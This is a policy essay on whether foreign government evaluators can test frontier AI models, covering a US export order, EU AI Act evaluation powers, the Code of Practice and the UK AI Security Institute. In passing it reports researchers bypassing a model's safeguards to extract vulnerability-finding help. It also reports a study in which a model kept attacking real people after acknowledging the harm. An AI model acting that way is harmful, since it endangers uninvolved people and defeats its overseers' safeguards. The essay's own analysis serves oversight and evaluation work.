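Most of these organisations got access to Mythos so they could defend their own systems. A bank that scans its code with the model doesn't check the model's safeguards or tell the public what it found, so wide access doesn't replace an evaluator like UK AISI.

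ENISA and Anthropic had much to settle even though both wanted a deal. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that their talks turned to a framework for secure access on the European side. They also had to agree what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos, according to Kauno diena's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. The Next Web reported that in June it was still undecided whether ENISA would be a commercial customer or get access under an arrangement between governments. Glasswing participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

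### The June export order

Anthropic released two successors on June 9, both built on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

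According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from them, though this is the company's own account of a dispute it was trying to win.

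UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not exempt it from the block. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the block covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals.

Some early testers, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, observes that keeping access depended on the export rule, not on merit. Constantin lists ENISA among those cut off, although by Bloomberg's later account ENISA was still negotiating and may have had little access to lose.

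On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. The letter granting this access also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the department's controls, as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department withdrew the controls completely on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity.

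After that, no exporter needed a licence for Mythos, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving the model to more partners at home and abroad. Its main product had just been shut down for 18 days, so it had good reason to ask first. The home state can therefore influence who gets access even when its written rules don't require its permission.

### What the EU can demand

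The EU has the strongest legal claim of any foreign authority. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. Developers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Mythos is too new to qualify.

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can do this to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks (large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause), particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

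The Commission can request access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, and can request source code. It must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's own testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

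The Commission can also appoint experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses them access, whereas Anthropic faces no such fine if it refuses a request from METR or UK AISI.

However, the Act applies only to models on the EU market, and in April Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale anywhere. Supplying a model commercially counts as putting it on the market even if it is free, so the argument that Mythos fell outside the Act weakened once organisations in France, Germany and other member states had it. A developer could still keep a dangerous model out of Europe altogether, and the Commission would then have nothing to restrict, even though criminals elsewhere could use the model against European hospitals. If a US order forbids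 what an EU request requires, the company cannot comply with both.

The Commission used its coming powers as a threat. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in May that once the powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By May 7 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, and Spain had asked for more coordination, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026).

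ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, less than six weeks after the powers took effect. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention a formal request, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The threat of using the powers may have helped, as may the end of the US export controls. OpenAI had already been more forthcoming. ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the same time, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Even with the legal power in force, ENISA had not yet received the newest model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

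### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, commit to testing their most capable models for systemic risks and to having independent external evaluators test them too.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through a full assessment. The second is when it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

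To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect trade secrets. These conditions are sensible, but the developer judges who meets them. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exemption could apply often.

The code also lets the developer choose the evaluator, so it gives no particular European body a right to test anything. Anthropic, for example, could try to satisfy the code by using an American non-profit. A European institute that wants to choose its own questions still needs either the Commission to use Article 92 or the developer to agree.

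### The United States and Britain

Neither the US nor the UK has a national law requiring developers to submit models for testing, although Illinois will require audits from 2028. Even so, the two countries are in very unequal positions.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluator | CAISI | UK AISI |
| Must developers submit models? | No; an executive order asks for them up to 30 days before other partners get them | No; UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements |
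| Power to stop sharing abroad | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 | Of little use against American companies |
| Other hold over developers | Most are based there | Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London |
| Publication | White House told CAISI to stop publishing assessments in June | UK AISI still publishes |
| Possible change | Bills in Congress would make assessments compulsory | Minister has not ruled out a law on testing before release |

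Britain's weakness became obvious in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable US organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The UK government pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before, and the article suggests that the next launch will show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception.

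*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by September 25 new models from both companies were going to bypass UK AISI, the second time in a month for Anthropic. The companies could not decide this alone, because the Trump administration blocked UK AISI's early access until October 11.

A British law requiring testing would help against a reluctant developer. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that testing should be compulsory. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but left legislation open, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). But no British law could have overridden the American block. It could only have barred untested models from sale in Britain, which would have harmed British users more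 than the American government. Google DeepMind is the only developer over which Britain has real power, and a law that bound it while its American rivals refused to comply would put it at a disadvantage.

### Should foreigners get in?

The security argument against wider access is strongest for a model like Mythos. Evaluators with access can use it to find unknown flaws in widely used software, and a government may prefer to exploit a flaw rather than report it. Each new tester also adds people who can leak and systems that can fail, as UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5 showed.

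Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so could see a British-led network of institutes with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". American companies might also worry that a foreign regulator would learn their secrets and favour its own country's developers.

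However, an AI-assisted attack could hurt people in any country. If thieves use a flaw in banking software to break into a Spanish bank, its customers have no vote in the US, and CAISI has no duty to consider their interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO it was deeply concerning that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks.

Refusing access to foreign evaluators also deprives Americans of useful work. Miles Brundage called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. One example of that work is AISI's follow-up study of its own incident, described in The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was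 a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked just as often. It would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. Anthropic did a separate analysis and said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, which is reassuring about use inside Anthropic but doesn't explain why the model behaved that way.

Shutting foreigners out also hurts trade. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argues that the embargo undermines the administration's own campaign to export American AI. A foreign customer that could lose a model overnight has good reason to look for another supplier. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the volatility of US policy undercuts global safety and governance.

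The security argument justifies refusing to hand over weights or lists of unfixed flaws. It is a much weaker reason to refuse supervised tests by an allied institute that has tested the same company's models for years, given that around 200 organisations already have access to Mythos Preview. Exposure to harm gives each country a good claim to know what the tests found and to have some way to check the findings, but it does not entitle every government to run Mythos.

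### Testing without handing over the model

Remote testing already gives a foreign evaluator substantial access. The evaluator sends prompts from its own country to the developer's servers. The model weights never leave those servers, and the developer can cut the connection immediately.

An evaluator that uses a model hosted abroad also sends its questions abroad, which is a drawback. If ENISA scans European software with a model on American servers, it may show an American company where that software is weak, and a US court or agency could try to obtain records of the scan. Under the EU's code, developers promise not to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, but someone would have to inspect the logs to check that they had kept this promise.

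Remote testing would be shown to work if a remote team found nearly as many planted faults as a team on the developer's premises, and if an inspection of the logs showed that the questions had stayed private. An order like the one in June would still stop it, because that order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

Sending staff to the developer's offices would not help either, although it otherwise allows deeper access and keeps secrets on site. Under the June order, a British evaluator working in San Francisco would have lost access on the same evening as a colleague in London.

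A standing US exemption for named foreign institutes and their staff would deal with this better than any choice of building. The Commerce Department's June 26 letter shows that it can write one. Adan and colleagues list geographic restrictions, time limits, renewal and publication requirements among the terms that determine what an evaluator can do. An exemption would need to settle all of these in advance. It would be worth having if it let visiting evaluators keep working during a dispute between the two governments and publish findings that embarrassed an American company.

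Sharing results is easier to arrange because no foreigner needs access to the model. CAISI could test it and send the report to allied governments in confidence, even if the White House did not want it published. But the recipients would learn only what CAISI had chosen to test, and might get nothing about their own languages, banks or power grids. They could ask CAISI to run a few tests of their choosing, and repeat a small sample of the tests remotely. A useful measure of the arrangement would be how often a report reached them before the model's release and led them to fix something. The recipients should be suspicious if the reports always favoured American developers.

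Mutual recognition goes further, in that each government would accept the other's assessment as meeting its own requirements. A developer would then go through one thorough evaluation instead of several hurried ones. This works best when both sides have similar rules and comparable methods. The EU currently has legal requirements, while American and British testing is voluntary. Methods differ too, as the gap between three institutes' scores in the International Network's pilot showed.

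The institutes could start by recognising each other's results on single tests instead of whole assessments. Several of them would take the same proficiency test, using at least one American and one European model with planted faults, to check whether each is as strict with its own country's companies as with foreign ones. If the institutes found the same serious faults and showed no favouritism over several rounds, a government could reasonably accept another government's result without repeating the test.
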